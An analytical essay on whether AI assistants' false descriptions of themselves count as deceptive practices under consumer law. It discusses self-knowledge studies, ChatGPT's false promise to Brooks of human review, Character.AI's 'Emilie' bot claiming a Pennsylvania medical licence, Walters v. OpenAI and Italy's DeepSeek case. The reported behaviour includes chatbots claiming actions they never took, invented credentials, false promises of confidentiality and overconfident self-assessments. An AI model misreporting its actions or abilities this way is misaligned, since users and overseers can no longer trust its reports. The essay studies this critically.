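Several studies have compared models' predictions about themselves with their later behavior. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

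The researchers then offered the models nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. They chose tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. After seeing their failures, some models became more selective and earned more. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted close to half the contracts, the ideal share, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. All the models still predicted success more than half the time. In a third experiment, on longer software repairs, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

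*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents that succeeded on 22 percent of tasks predicted success on 77 percent. Someone who relied on that forecast to delegate 100 tasks would expect 77 finished jobs and get 22. The estimates were most accurate when the researchers told the agent to look for bugs in the work, which suggests that the wording of a question affects how much a model overrates itself.

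In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model's account of its behaviour reflects anything specific to that model. Across nine sets of tests, they measured how often models did things like abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a company's policy. Then they asked each model to predict its own rates. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But a model's behaviour correlated slightly more with its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), and more still with what other models predicted about themselves (0.35).

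The models therefore seem to draw on a general picture of AI assistants, with little special knowledge of themselves. They were also biased in their own favour. Their predictions of harmful behaviour averaged 15 percentage points lower when the question was about "you" than when it was about AI agents in general. The study found no clear sign of better self-knowledge in the larger models it tested, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar bias in general self-ratings, with nearly all models placing themselves close to the "knowledgeable" end of the scale.

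None of these studies asked models which buttons and tools their products have, and a model may answer that more accurately if its instructions describe them. But the studies are relevant to substantiation, because a company that asked its assistant how reliable it was, and then let it repeat the answer to customers, would not have a reasonable basis for the claim.

### How often a false statement must recur

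ChatGPT's promise to Brooks is an express claim, like "Done, I've sent it". Section 5 covers deceptive "acts or practices", wording that doesn't require the deception to be repeated. But the FTC may bring a case only if it believes the case would serve the public interest, and one isolated sentence to one user would rarely justify that.

Brooks received the promise several times, in more than one conversation, so a random slip is unlikely. It would matter more if other users received it too. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so even if only one in a million received such a promise in a given week, that would be 800 people. OpenAI could argue that a fault this rare is not a practice. But the share of users asking for a report who receive a false promise is a more useful figure, because most users never ask ChatGPT to report anything. Including them makes the fault look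 rarer than it is for the people who ask.

A regulator could measure how often ChatGPT makes this false promise by asking it to report the conversation in many separate chats. If none of about 300 requests produced a false promise, the rule of three would support a rate below 1 percent. But the test chats would have to resemble real ones. Brooks made his request after weeks of conversation, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can weaken in long chats, so 300 requests in new chats would be poor evidence about users like him.

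*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. It found that the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2 percent of its messages, and that such claims were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers chose these users because they had been harmed, so the figure can't be generalized to the average user, and another AI model classified most of the messages. But the study suggests that false self-descriptions can become a regular feature of some long conversations, where a company could look for them.

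### What a reasonable consumer would believe

Most people who use ChatGPT know that it gets facts wrong, but they may still trust its statements about its own actions. A banking app's message that a payment has gone through is nearly always right, because it comes from the system that made the payment. ChatGPT's "this conversation is now logged" looks like the same kind of message, but it comes from a model that generates plausible text, and a reasonable user could easily miss the difference.

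Adler's reaction is strong evidence that an ordinary customer could reasonably believe the promise, because he had worked at OpenAI for four years and still had to ask the company whether it was true. Adler also told Nolan that people broadly understand that AI makes mistakes but hope that humans are watching and will catch the worst cases, a hope the promise seemed to confirm.

The FTC would consider how ordinary users would understand the promise, even though OpenAI might argue that Brooks was not a typical consumer because he had spent three weeks in a delusion. By the time he asked for a report, he had realized that the discoveries were false and was sceptical enough to demand proof. The FTC could also argue that people who ask a chatbot to report itself are often distressed and that a company should expect this, but that argument is weaker because OpenAI sells ChatGPT to the general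 public.

Moore and colleagues cite national surveys in which 24 percent of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health and 16 percent reported using AI for companionship. A false promise of human help may therefore matter to many people. But a person can use a chatbot for support without believing that it can summon anyone, and the available surveys are less informative about what users believe than about who uses chatbots.

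A survey for a deception case could show one group of users a conversation containing ChatGPT's promise and another group the same conversation without it, then ask both groups whether they thought a person at OpenAI would read the conversation. If a much larger share of the first group said yes, the promise probably caused the difference. The FTC would not need the survey to establish what the promise means, since the claim is express, but the survey would help rebut a company's argument that nobody believes what a chatbot says about itself.

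The notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" supports OpenAI's side of this argument, and *Walters v. OpenAI* shows that such a warning can count heavily in court. But the notice also tells users to check important information, and Brooks had no independent way to check whether a report had reached OpenAI's staff. He could only ask ChatGPT again or write to the company.

### Materiality after the sale

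Like the subscriber who thought her email had gone out, someone who believes OpenAI's safety team has the conversation may not write to the company, warn other people or look for help elsewhere. Brooks did write to OpenAI, but that does not make the promise immaterial, because the FTC considers how a claim is likely to affect consumers in general.

Materiality is easier to show on safety grounds, because the FTC presumes that a claim is material if it significantly concerns health or safety. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported "psychological harm" as a high-severity incident. If a user had described plans for suicide and received the same promise, waiting for a review that was never coming would clearly be dangerous.

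Another argument is that Brooks paid monthly for ChatGPT Plus, and a user may be more willing to keep paying for a product that seems to take complaints seriously. This effect is plausible but probably small. It would be larger for a claim about the product's main function, such as an email assistant's claim to have sent an email.

ChatGPT had also helped to sell Brooks the subscription. Within a week of his first questions about mathematics, it told him that an upgrade would "remove friction and let us collaborate almost like lab partners", and he bought one. The statement was clearly material, since it came before the purchase and recommended it. It is less clear whether the statement was false. The paid plan may well have removed some limits on use, and "almost like lab partners" is close to puffery. The better argument would be that ChatGPT had already convinced him he had a discovery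 to work on, so the net impression of the whole conversation was false even if the description of the upgrade was accurate.

Replit's false denial would be material for a different reason. A customer who believes deleted data can't be recovered may spend days rebuilding it, or pay someone else to. Like Cursor's invented device limit, the denial could be material even though it made the product look worse than it was.

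### The case for liability

Such self-descriptions are specific and false, and users have little chance to check them. The company knows what its product can do and can test whether its self-descriptions are accurate. If OpenAI had printed "We will review your report" beside a button that did nothing, the FTC could easily call that statement deceptive, and the effect on Brooks would have been much the same.

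Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) give some support to this view in *Algorithmic UDAP* (UDAP stands for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices"). Their paper is mainly about discrimination in lending, but they argue in a short section that some hallucinations plausibly meet the legal definition of deception. They doubt that general disclaimers would protect companies, particularly when a chatbot appears where people expect authoritative advice. They cite *FTC v. FleetCor*, in which a court held that "tiny, inscrutable print" did not correct the impression left by advertisements for fuel cards.

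The comparison with *FleetCor* is imperfect, since ChatGPT's notice is short and readable, and people wrote the fuel-card advertising. Gillis and colleagues are also thinking of bad advice on subjects such as medicine and tax. But their reasoning arguably applies more strongly to an assistant's claims about itself, because a patient can check a chatbot's medical advice with a doctor, whereas only OpenAI could tell Brooks whether his report existed.

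They add that a separate federal law bans "abusive" practices by companies that sell consumer financial products, including practices that take unreasonable advantage of a customer's reliance. That law would not cover OpenAI's promise to Brooks, but it might cover a bank's assistant that falsely said "I've disputed that charge for you", especially if the customer then missed the deadline for disputing it.

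### The case against liability

The best argument against liability is that deception law developed to control what sellers choose to tell buyers, and a company does not choose its assistant's sentences in that way. With hundreds of millions of users, even a very accurate assistant will make some false statements about itself every day. If each one were a violation, a company could comply only by withdrawing the product or stopping it from discussing itself. That could leave users worse off, because an assistant that refuses to say whether it can send email is less useful than one that is nearly always right.

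Unfairness may suit the problem better than deception. As Gillis and colleagues explain, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This test would let the FTC weigh the harm from false self-descriptions against the value of the assistant. The result would depend heavily on which harms and benefits the FTC compared. The benefits of ChatGPT as a whole would outweigh almost any single fault, but a false promise to contact staff has no benefit of its own. Gillis and colleagues favour the narrower comparison in lending cases, and it seems right here too if the company could stop the false promises without making the assistant much less useful.

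Companies can probably prevent false claims about completed actions. The email company could have its software display "Sent" only when the mail server confirms it, and check the assistant's reply against that record. OpenAI could give ChatGPT a working report function or tell it that it has none, then test the result in long conversations. Adler found that OpenAI already had automated tools capable of detecting excessive flattery in Brooks's chats, so a similar check for false promises of human review seems plausible. Correcting every vague statement about how clever or careful an assistant is would be much harder, but those statements are also less likely to mislead anyone about something specific.

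The case for liability therefore seems strongest when an assistant repeatedly claims to have taken a particular action and the company knows about the problem and has a practical way to fix it. Deception does not require knowledge, but knowledge largely answers the objection that the company could not have prevented the statement. OpenAI had notice from Brooks's emails in 2025 and from Adler's inquiry. If ChatGPT kept making the same promise long afterwards, OpenAI would struggle to call it an unforeseeable error.

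The FTC cases discussed so far all rest on what companies told customers or failed to tell them, not on what a general-purpose assistant generated about itself. Brooks's own suit also makes little use of the theory that an assistant's false claims about itself can be legally deceptive. Its consumer protection claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI practised psychology without a licence and marketed the model as safe while concealing its dangers. The suit includes the false promise among its facts, but the consumer protection claim does not single it out as a deceptive statement.

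This may be because the promise caused little of the harm for which Brooks seeks compensation. He had already lost time, work and reputation when ChatGPT made it, and the only loss he identifies in the consumer claim is his subscription fee. According to the Tech Justice Law Project complaint, OpenAI's terms also require arbitration and limit damages to the greater of $100 and what the user paid, although Brooks argues that those terms are invalid. The FTC, which never agreed to OpenAI's terms, would face neither problem if it sought only an order to stop the false promises.

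## Pennsylvania v. Character.AI: a chatbot that claims a medical licence

Pennsylvania's case, unlike Brooks's, rests entirely on a chatbot's false description of itself. On 1 May 2026 the state sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, because one of the site's chatbots had claimed to be a licensed doctor. According to McDermott's *Character flaw*, this was the first enforcement action to accuse an AI chatbot of practising medicine without authority.

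### The investigator and "Emilie"

Character.AI's users create characters for other people to talk to, and the company's language model generates what the characters say. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), Character.AI has more than 18 million characters and more than 20 million monthly users. The basic service is free, and a premium subscription costs $9.99 a month.

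The petition alleges that an investigator for the department opened a free account in Harrisburg and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character called "Emilie", described on the site as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told the chatbot that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. It mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it said it could, because this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

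The chatbot also claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist in Britain. When the investigator asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it replied, "yes… I actually am licensed in PA", said it had worked in Philadelphia for a time, and gave an invalid licence number.

Emilie was popular, with about 45,500 user interactions by 17 April 2026. But an interaction could be a single message, so far fewer people may have used the character, and many of them may never have asked about a licence.

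Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, it said users create the characters, which are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying". It added that every chat carries prominent disclaimers that a character is not a real person and that users should not rely on it for professional advice.

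### Why the state used its medical law

The choice of statute probably depended largely on who was suing. The attorney general and local district attorneys enforce Pennsylvania's general law against deceiving consumers, the Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Law. The Department of State, which licenses professionals, is part of the governor's administration, while the attorney general is elected separately. Under the Medical Practice Act, the state's medical board can itself ask a court for an injunction.

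The medical law also requires less proof than a deception claim. It prohibits practising medicine, or attempting to offer to practise it, without a valid licence. The state argues in its petition that using the title "psychiatrist" to hold oneself out as authorized to practise is itself a violation. If the court agrees, the state must show that the character claimed this authority, that nobody held a licence to support the claim, and that Character Technologies is responsible. In a deception case, the state would also have to address the reasonable-consumer test and materiality.

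Under the Act, the state also need not show that anyone "is individually injured". Licensing laws are meant to stop unqualified people before they hurt a patient. The petition's only detailed example involves an investigator, but the case can go ahead without a patient who took Emilie's advice.

The FTC doesn't need an injured consumer to bring a deception case either, so this advantage is smaller than it seems. The difference from private litigation is greater. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) lists private suits over deceptive chatbots as a separate risk for companies, but a private plaintiff under Pennsylvania's consumer law must have bought or leased something and lost money or property as a result. Someone who talked to Emilie on a free account would struggle to show that.

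The medical law is also difficult to apply because it was written with human impostors in mind. Character Technologies never claimed to be a doctor. Under the petition's theory, the company practises medicine "by allowing" a character to present itself as a doctor, so the court has to attribute the character's words to the company. A user seems to have written Emilie's description, which raises the problems of Section 230 and user-made characters discussed with *Moffatt*. But the model almost certainly supplied the licence number, because the number appeared in answer to the investigator's question.

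The state could also argue that the chatbot practised medicine when it offered to assess him. Cooley (2026), another law firm, quotes Pennsylvania's definition of medicine, which covers the "art and science" of curing disease and preserving health. That could cover any chatbot that discusses a user's symptoms, even one that never claims a qualification. The argument about false authority is narrower and seems a better basis for the case.

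### A standing disclaimer and a direct answer

If the attorney general had brought a deception case, the company's best argument would have been that its users know they are role-playing. According to Cooley, the chats carry notices that characters are not real people and that users should treat everything the characters say as fiction. These notices are much more relevant to Emilie's claim than a notice that an assistant makes mistakes, because a fictional person can't hold a real medical licence.

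The setting also supports the company. "You are her patient" reads like a stage direction, and the investigator had created his own character for the conversation. Nobody thinks an actor breaks the law by calling himself a doctor in a hospital drama. According to Dechert, a law firm that has analysed the suit, the company argues that someone who has been told an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

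The state's best answer is that an actor doesn't take questions about a viewer's own depression. A person who describes symptoms and then asks whether the chatbot is licensed in his state may be trying to find out what is fiction and what isn't. The chatbot answered as if it were a real doctor and gave him the kind of number patients use to check a doctor's licence. A general notice had told him not to trust the character, but this reply implied that he could trust its claim to be licensed.

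The order of the statements affects the net impression. In *Cyberspace.com* the misleading message came before the small print, but on Character.AI the user sees the warning first and the chatbot then contradicts it. If a shop's sign says "no refunds" and a shop assistant tells a customer that this doesn't apply to her coat, she will reasonably believe the assistant. The comparison is imperfect because the Character.AI notice, unlike the shop sign, warns users about the chatbot itself.

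A user could also accept both statements. He might understand that Emilie is software and still conclude that a real psychiatrist supervises it, or that Pennsylvania has approved it to assess patients. Neither belief is foolish, since hospitals use AI products that people supervise. The state would need to show only that a significant minority of reasonable users would believe one of these things. It could also argue that the relevant users are people who search for "psychiatry", some of whom will be looking for help. The company would reply that it offers the site to everyone as entertainment.

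Whether Emilie's answer is deceptive probably depends on the conversation. If a novelist rehearsing a scene asks Emilie for a licence number, she gets what she wanted and is not deceived. Someone who asks the same question after describing weeks of exhaustion has a good claim to a true answer. A model cannot always distinguish these users, but the company could have every character briefly drop its role when a user asks about professional credentials. This would interrupt the novelist's scene only slightly and would remove the contradiction the state relies on.

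The role-play argument still matters under the Medical Practice Act, even though the Act has no reasonable-consumer test. If an actor playing a doctor is not holding himself out as one, it must be because his audience knows he is acting. The court may therefore have to consider what Emilie's users understood before it can decide whether anyone held Emilie out as a doctor.

### Promises of confidentiality

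A year before the lawsuit, advocacy groups sent a complaint about therapist characters to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state. The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) accused Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, which also hosts user-made characters, of enabling chatbots to practise without a licence. It also alleged that the platforms offered no patient confidentiality, gave users inadequate warnings and broke their own terms of use, according to *Coalition alleges that AI therapy chatbots are practicing medicine without a license* (2025). The complaint's signatories included the Tech Justice Law Project, which later filed Brooks's suit.

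The Consumer Federation and the US PIRG Education Fund also tested a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) quotes the chatbot as saying, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

This promise is harder to defend as role-play than Emilie's claim to hold a licence. The therapist is fictional, but the user's secrets may be real, and the company stores them. A notice that the character is not a real person gives the user no information about who can read the conversation. The promise is also very likely to be material, because people tell a therapist things they would not write on a public website.

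Character Technologies' bankruptcy has shown how false the promise could be. The company put its platform up for sale in October 2026, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal includes users' chats. The deal affects about 21 million US accounts, more than 2 million of which belong to minors. Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions have objected to an unrestricted transfer.

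Consumer protection law would suit the promise of confidentiality better than Pennsylvania's medical law, since a false statement about data storage is not a claim to be a doctor. Texas took that approach in August 2025, when Attorney General Ken Paxton began investigating Character.AI and Meta AI Studio for possible deceptive trade practices. He said chatbots had impersonated licensed mental health professionals and invented qualifications. He also contrasted the chatbots' assurances of confidentiality with terms of service under which the companies logged conversations and used them for purposes such as targeted advertising.

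Texas has apparently not sued Character.AI. In October 2026, other states told the bankruptcy court that only Kentucky's attorney general had sued the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Those states said their investigations had found possible violations involving chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. They had tried to negotiate terms with the company but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy.

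### Spotlight PA's test of other sites

Other chatbots have made claims like Emilie's. In *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*, White (2026) repeated the state's investigation on other services for the news organization Spotlight PA. White looked for ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, picked a ready-made doctor or created one by writing a description, listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to be licensed and gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed when tested the same way.

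Some of the five results are stronger evidence of deception than others. Replika's chatbot at first said it could not give medical advice and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after White told it that it was a doctor, which comes close to dictating the answer. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" is more like Emilie, because the character already existed and had more than 37,000 "connectors" when White found it, so users did not have to invent a doctor themselves.

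A test by one reporter can't establish how often these chatbots claim a licence. But the answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that developers can prevent the claim, which weakens any argument that it is an unavoidable hallucination. A company that runs a role-playing site could reply that, unlike the general assistants, it sells fiction. That is a fair reason to let a character call itself a doctor, but a much weaker reason to let it give a licence number to someone who has asked for a diagnosis.

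### The lawsuit after the bankruptcy

Pennsylvania asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues. In *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the state said it wanted the company to stop presenting its chatbots as licensed medical professionals who can give advice. As of early December 2026, the Commonwealth Court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

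Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers. Pennsylvania could probably still seek an injunction, although a money judgment would be harder to collect.

The state faces a larger problem because the defendant, Character Technologies, may soon stop running the site. On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the consumer platform with a bid worth more than $32 million. A bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, must approve the sale and is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December. An injunction against Character Technologies might not bind the new owner,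 so Pennsylvania might have to sue again.

According to Bot Mutiny, the states want any buyer, as conditions of the sale, to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys, and to stop making misleading claims about whether characters are human. If Shannon wrote these conditions into the sale, Pennsylvania would get most of what it sued for, but no court would have decided whether a company practises medicine when its chatbot claims a licence.

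### Laws aimed at the claim itself

Some newer laws try to avoid the argument over what users understood. California's AB 489, signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. California already prohibited people without a licence from using certain professional titles and terms. AB 489 lets the state's health licensing boards enforce those prohibitions against a company that develops or deploys an AI system using the terms in its advertising or "functionality". The law therefore covers what a chatbot says about itself as well as how it is marketed, and it largely settles whether the chatbot's claims can be attributed to the company. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

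AB 489 also bans wording which implies that advice from an AI system comes from a licensed human. A clear notice that no human is present could help a company defend against this second ban. It would help much less with the first, because a false claim to hold a licence is still false with such a notice. On the facts Pennsylvania alleges, a California board would have a strong case over Emilie without a survey of what users believed. The board might still have to decide whether a character in an obvious medical drama "implies" that anyone holds a licence.

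A bill that New York senators were considering in 2026, S7263A, addresses disclaimers more directly. It would make a chatbot's owner liable for damages if the chatbot gave substantive advice or did anything else that would be a crime if an unlicensed person did it. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not be enough to avoid liability. Private individuals could sue if they showed actual harm, whereas AB 489 relies on licensing boards for enforcement. Character.AI might argue that its notice goes further than telling users they are talking to a machine, because it describes the characters' statements as fiction.

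Other states restrict AI therapy itself as well as false claims to be licensed. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A ban is easier to apply to a chatbot that acts as a therapist, because the state doesn't have to prove that the chatbot made false claims about its qualifications. But a ban also stops companies from offering a therapy chatbot that discloses that it is unlicensed software, which AB 489 could allow.

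## Walters v. OpenAI and the Italian DeepSeek case: what a warning about errors is worth

Character.AI tells users to treat everything a character says as fiction, while general-purpose assistants usually warn only that their answers may contain mistakes. A Georgia court gave this kind of warning considerable weight in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in May 2025. Seven months later, Italy's competition authority closed a consumer protection case against the Chinese company DeepSeek after the company agreed to make its warning clearer. Neither case was about an assistant's description of itself, but in *Walters* ChatGPT misstated its abilities shortly before it produced the disputed accusation.

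### How ChatGPT came to accuse Mark Walters

Frederick Riehl edits AmmoLand.com, a gun rights website, and in 2023 he sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington State, and Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) uses the chat logs to reconstruct the exchange. Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then opened a new chat and gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not "read or retrieve any documents", which was true of the version he was using.

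Riehl entered the link again. ChatGPT apologized, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer, whom it did not name. Riehl asked "can you read this" and gave the link a third time. ChatGPT answered yes and identified the defendant as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and a friend of Riehl's. The real complaint did not mention Walters, who had never been the foundation's treasurer.

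Riehl already had a copy of the complaint and established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. He never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation a month later.

### Why Walters lost

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. She gave three reasons, each enough to decide the case (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

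Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts" about the plaintiff. Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's answer that way. Riehl had accepted terms of use that mentioned incorrect output, and a line under the text box read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He also knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional" answers. Dori (2025), in *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, notes that Cason also relied on ChatGPT's own, more specific warnings that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped before the date of the lawsuit. According to the chat log, ChatGPT gave the second warning only after the accusation, when Riehl asked for news reports about the case.

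Cason's second ground was fault. Walters had to show at least negligence, but he offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce hallucinations industry-leading. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product known to hallucinate. Cason rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was. Cason counted OpenAI's warnings as part of that care, and Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes the order's description of them as "robust and recurrent". As a public figure, Walters also had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was probably false, which is almost impossible when nobody at the company sees the text before the user does.

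The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that the answer had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI to correct it, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

OpenAI did not argue in its motion that ChatGPT's words belonged to someone else, and it did not rely on Section 230, so the case did not test whether those words could be attributed to OpenAI.

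The finding about the reasonable reader is narrower than it appears, because few readers are as well placed as Riehl was. Even he testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in non-public files, and he searched online for embezzlement accusations. OpenAI answered that no reasonable user would have read the output that way. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, says the suit is so weak that it offers only limited lessons, but adds that if the disclaimers alone are enough to defeat liability, "this litigation genre is moot".

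OpenAI also stressed that Riehl and Walters both entered the same prompts the next day and could not reproduce the error. Two failed attempts are weak evidence that the error was rare. Even if ChatGPT made the accusation 30 percent of the time, two attempts would both fail to reproduce it about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

### What carries over to consumer deception

Any AI company could use *Walters* in a deception case to argue that a warning is part of the context in which people read an answer and can change what the answer means to them. This argument fits the net impression test. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, approves of the ruling because it encourages companies both to warn users and to reduce errors.

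But a defamation court and the FTC would consider different readers. Cason considered a reasonable person who knew what Riehl knew, and Riehl's own disbelief of the accusation helped OpenAI. The FTC would ask whether an answer was likely to mislead a significant minority of the product's ordinary users, most of whom do not have the true document to check it against. The FTC would not need to prove negligence or damages, so OpenAI's second and third grounds would not defeat a section 5 case. Those grounds would matter more if the FTC sought money under section 19.

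Defamation law also protects the person a statement is about, while consumer law protects the person who receives it. Riehl was able to check a claim about Walters by reading the complaint and calling the foundation. A user who wants to know what ChatGPT can do has fewer places to look and may well ask ChatGPT itself.

This makes ChatGPT's answers about the link more relevant here than the accusation. Cason treated its first reply, that it could not read documents online, as a warning. The warning was specific, true and well timed, but ChatGPT then withdrew it by claiming to have read the document and answering yes when Riehl asked whether it could. That reversal hardly mattered in the defamation case, but it would be central to a deception case about whether ChatGPT could open links. A user who didn't have the complaint might reasonably conclude that the second attempt had worked, since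 web pages that fail to load at first often load on a second try.

Plaintiffs in later defamation suits have stronger facts. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers cancelled contracts after an AI-written search summary wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. If that is right, some readers believed the summary regardless of Google's notices. The activist Robby Starbuck alleged that Meta's assistant kept linking him to the January 2021 Capitol riot for months after he told the company this was false. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court decided whether a general warning still protects a company that knows about a specific false claim.

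### The Italian case against DeepSeek

Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), also enforces consumer law. In April 2025 it opened its case against DeepSeek under the articles of the Italian Consumer Code that implement the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The Directive bans commercial practices likely to deceive the average consumer, described as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" (quoted in Dickinson). This resembles the American "reasonable consumer" standard, but the FTC can act when a practice misleads only a significant minority, while the European test centres on a typical member of the audience.

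The Directive also prohibits misleading omissions. A company makes one if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and the omission is likely to lead to a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. Giving the information unclearly or too late counts as leaving it out.

*Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), from Italy's communications regulator AGCOM, sets out AGCM's charge at length. The only notice in DeepSeek's chat window read "AI-generated, for reference only", and it appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. AGCM considered the notice too generic to tell an average consumer that the model invents things. The home page, registration page and log-in page carried no warning. DeepSeek did admit in its terms of use that answers "may contain errors or omissions", but the terms were also only in English, and users could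 reach them only by scrolling to the bottom of the home page and clicking a link.

DeepSeek's service was free, and the company ran no advertising campaigns in Italy. AGCM argued that choosing DeepSeek over a competitor was still a "commercial decision", because users would make it in the mistaken belief that they could rely fully on the answers. It added that the missing warning could also affect what people later did because of those answers. This second argument would cover the subscriber who did not write to her client because the assistant claimed to have sent the email. It is easier to challenge, since the Directive mainly concerns decisions about buying, keeping or using a product. Neither argument depends on attribution, because both concern an omission.

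DeepSeek replied that no company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that its existing notices were adequate. It nevertheless offered commitments, which DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025) sets out with pictures of each notice:

- A permanent line in Italian under the chat box: "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies."
- A similar line on the registration page, above the button that creates an account.
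- An extra notice at the end of answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance.
- Terms of use in Italian, linked from the chat window and the registration page.
- Staff training in Italian consumer law, and technical work to reduce hallucinations.

AGCM (2025) made these commitments binding on 16 December 2025 and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek had 90 days, until mid-March 2026, to carry out the commitments, which have no end date. If DeepSeek fails to comply, AGCM can fine it €10,000 to €10 million, and if it fails repeatedly, AGCM can suspend its business for up to 30 days.

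AGCM said it preferred the new notice because it mentions inaccuracies and contains a direct instruction, strengthened by "always", to check the answers. The old notice described the answers as "for reference only". The authority also considered the new notice's typeface, size and colour, and the link to the full terms. It did not report testing whether Italian users noticed the new wording or changed their behaviour because of it.

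The technical commitment is harder to enforce. DeepSeek promised to reduce several kinds of hallucination through better training data, rewards that penalize invented answers, and access to current sources, but it set no target rate. One kind it listed, "behavioral hallucinations", could include a false report of an action, but DeepSeek did not define the term. AGCM considered the notices sufficient by themselves and treated the technical work as a welcome addition.

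AGCM closed similar cases against the French company Mistral and the operator of NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. Mistral already had more warnings than DeepSeek. According to AGCM's decision, the company pointed to a help page about hallucinations, a pop-up with its terms at first use, and advice within the answers. NOVA AI's commitments are the most relevant to capability misstatements. Under the commitments described in AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026), the operator must make clear that its app only provides a single interface to other companies' chatbots and does not combine or process their answers. This gives consumers specific information about what the product does not do.

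### What providers warn about

The notices in these cases are much alike:

| Provider | Where the warning appeared | What it told users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Terms of use, March 2023 | Output may not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts" |
| OpenAI | Under the chat box, May 2023 | ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information |
| OpenAI | Terms of use, June 2025 | Output may be inaccurate, and users must evaluate it and not treat it as their only source |
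| DeepSeek | Terms of use, 2025 | Output may contain errors and is not professional advice |
| DeepSeek | Under the chat box in Italian, from the 2025 commitments | Answers may contain inaccuracies, so always check them |
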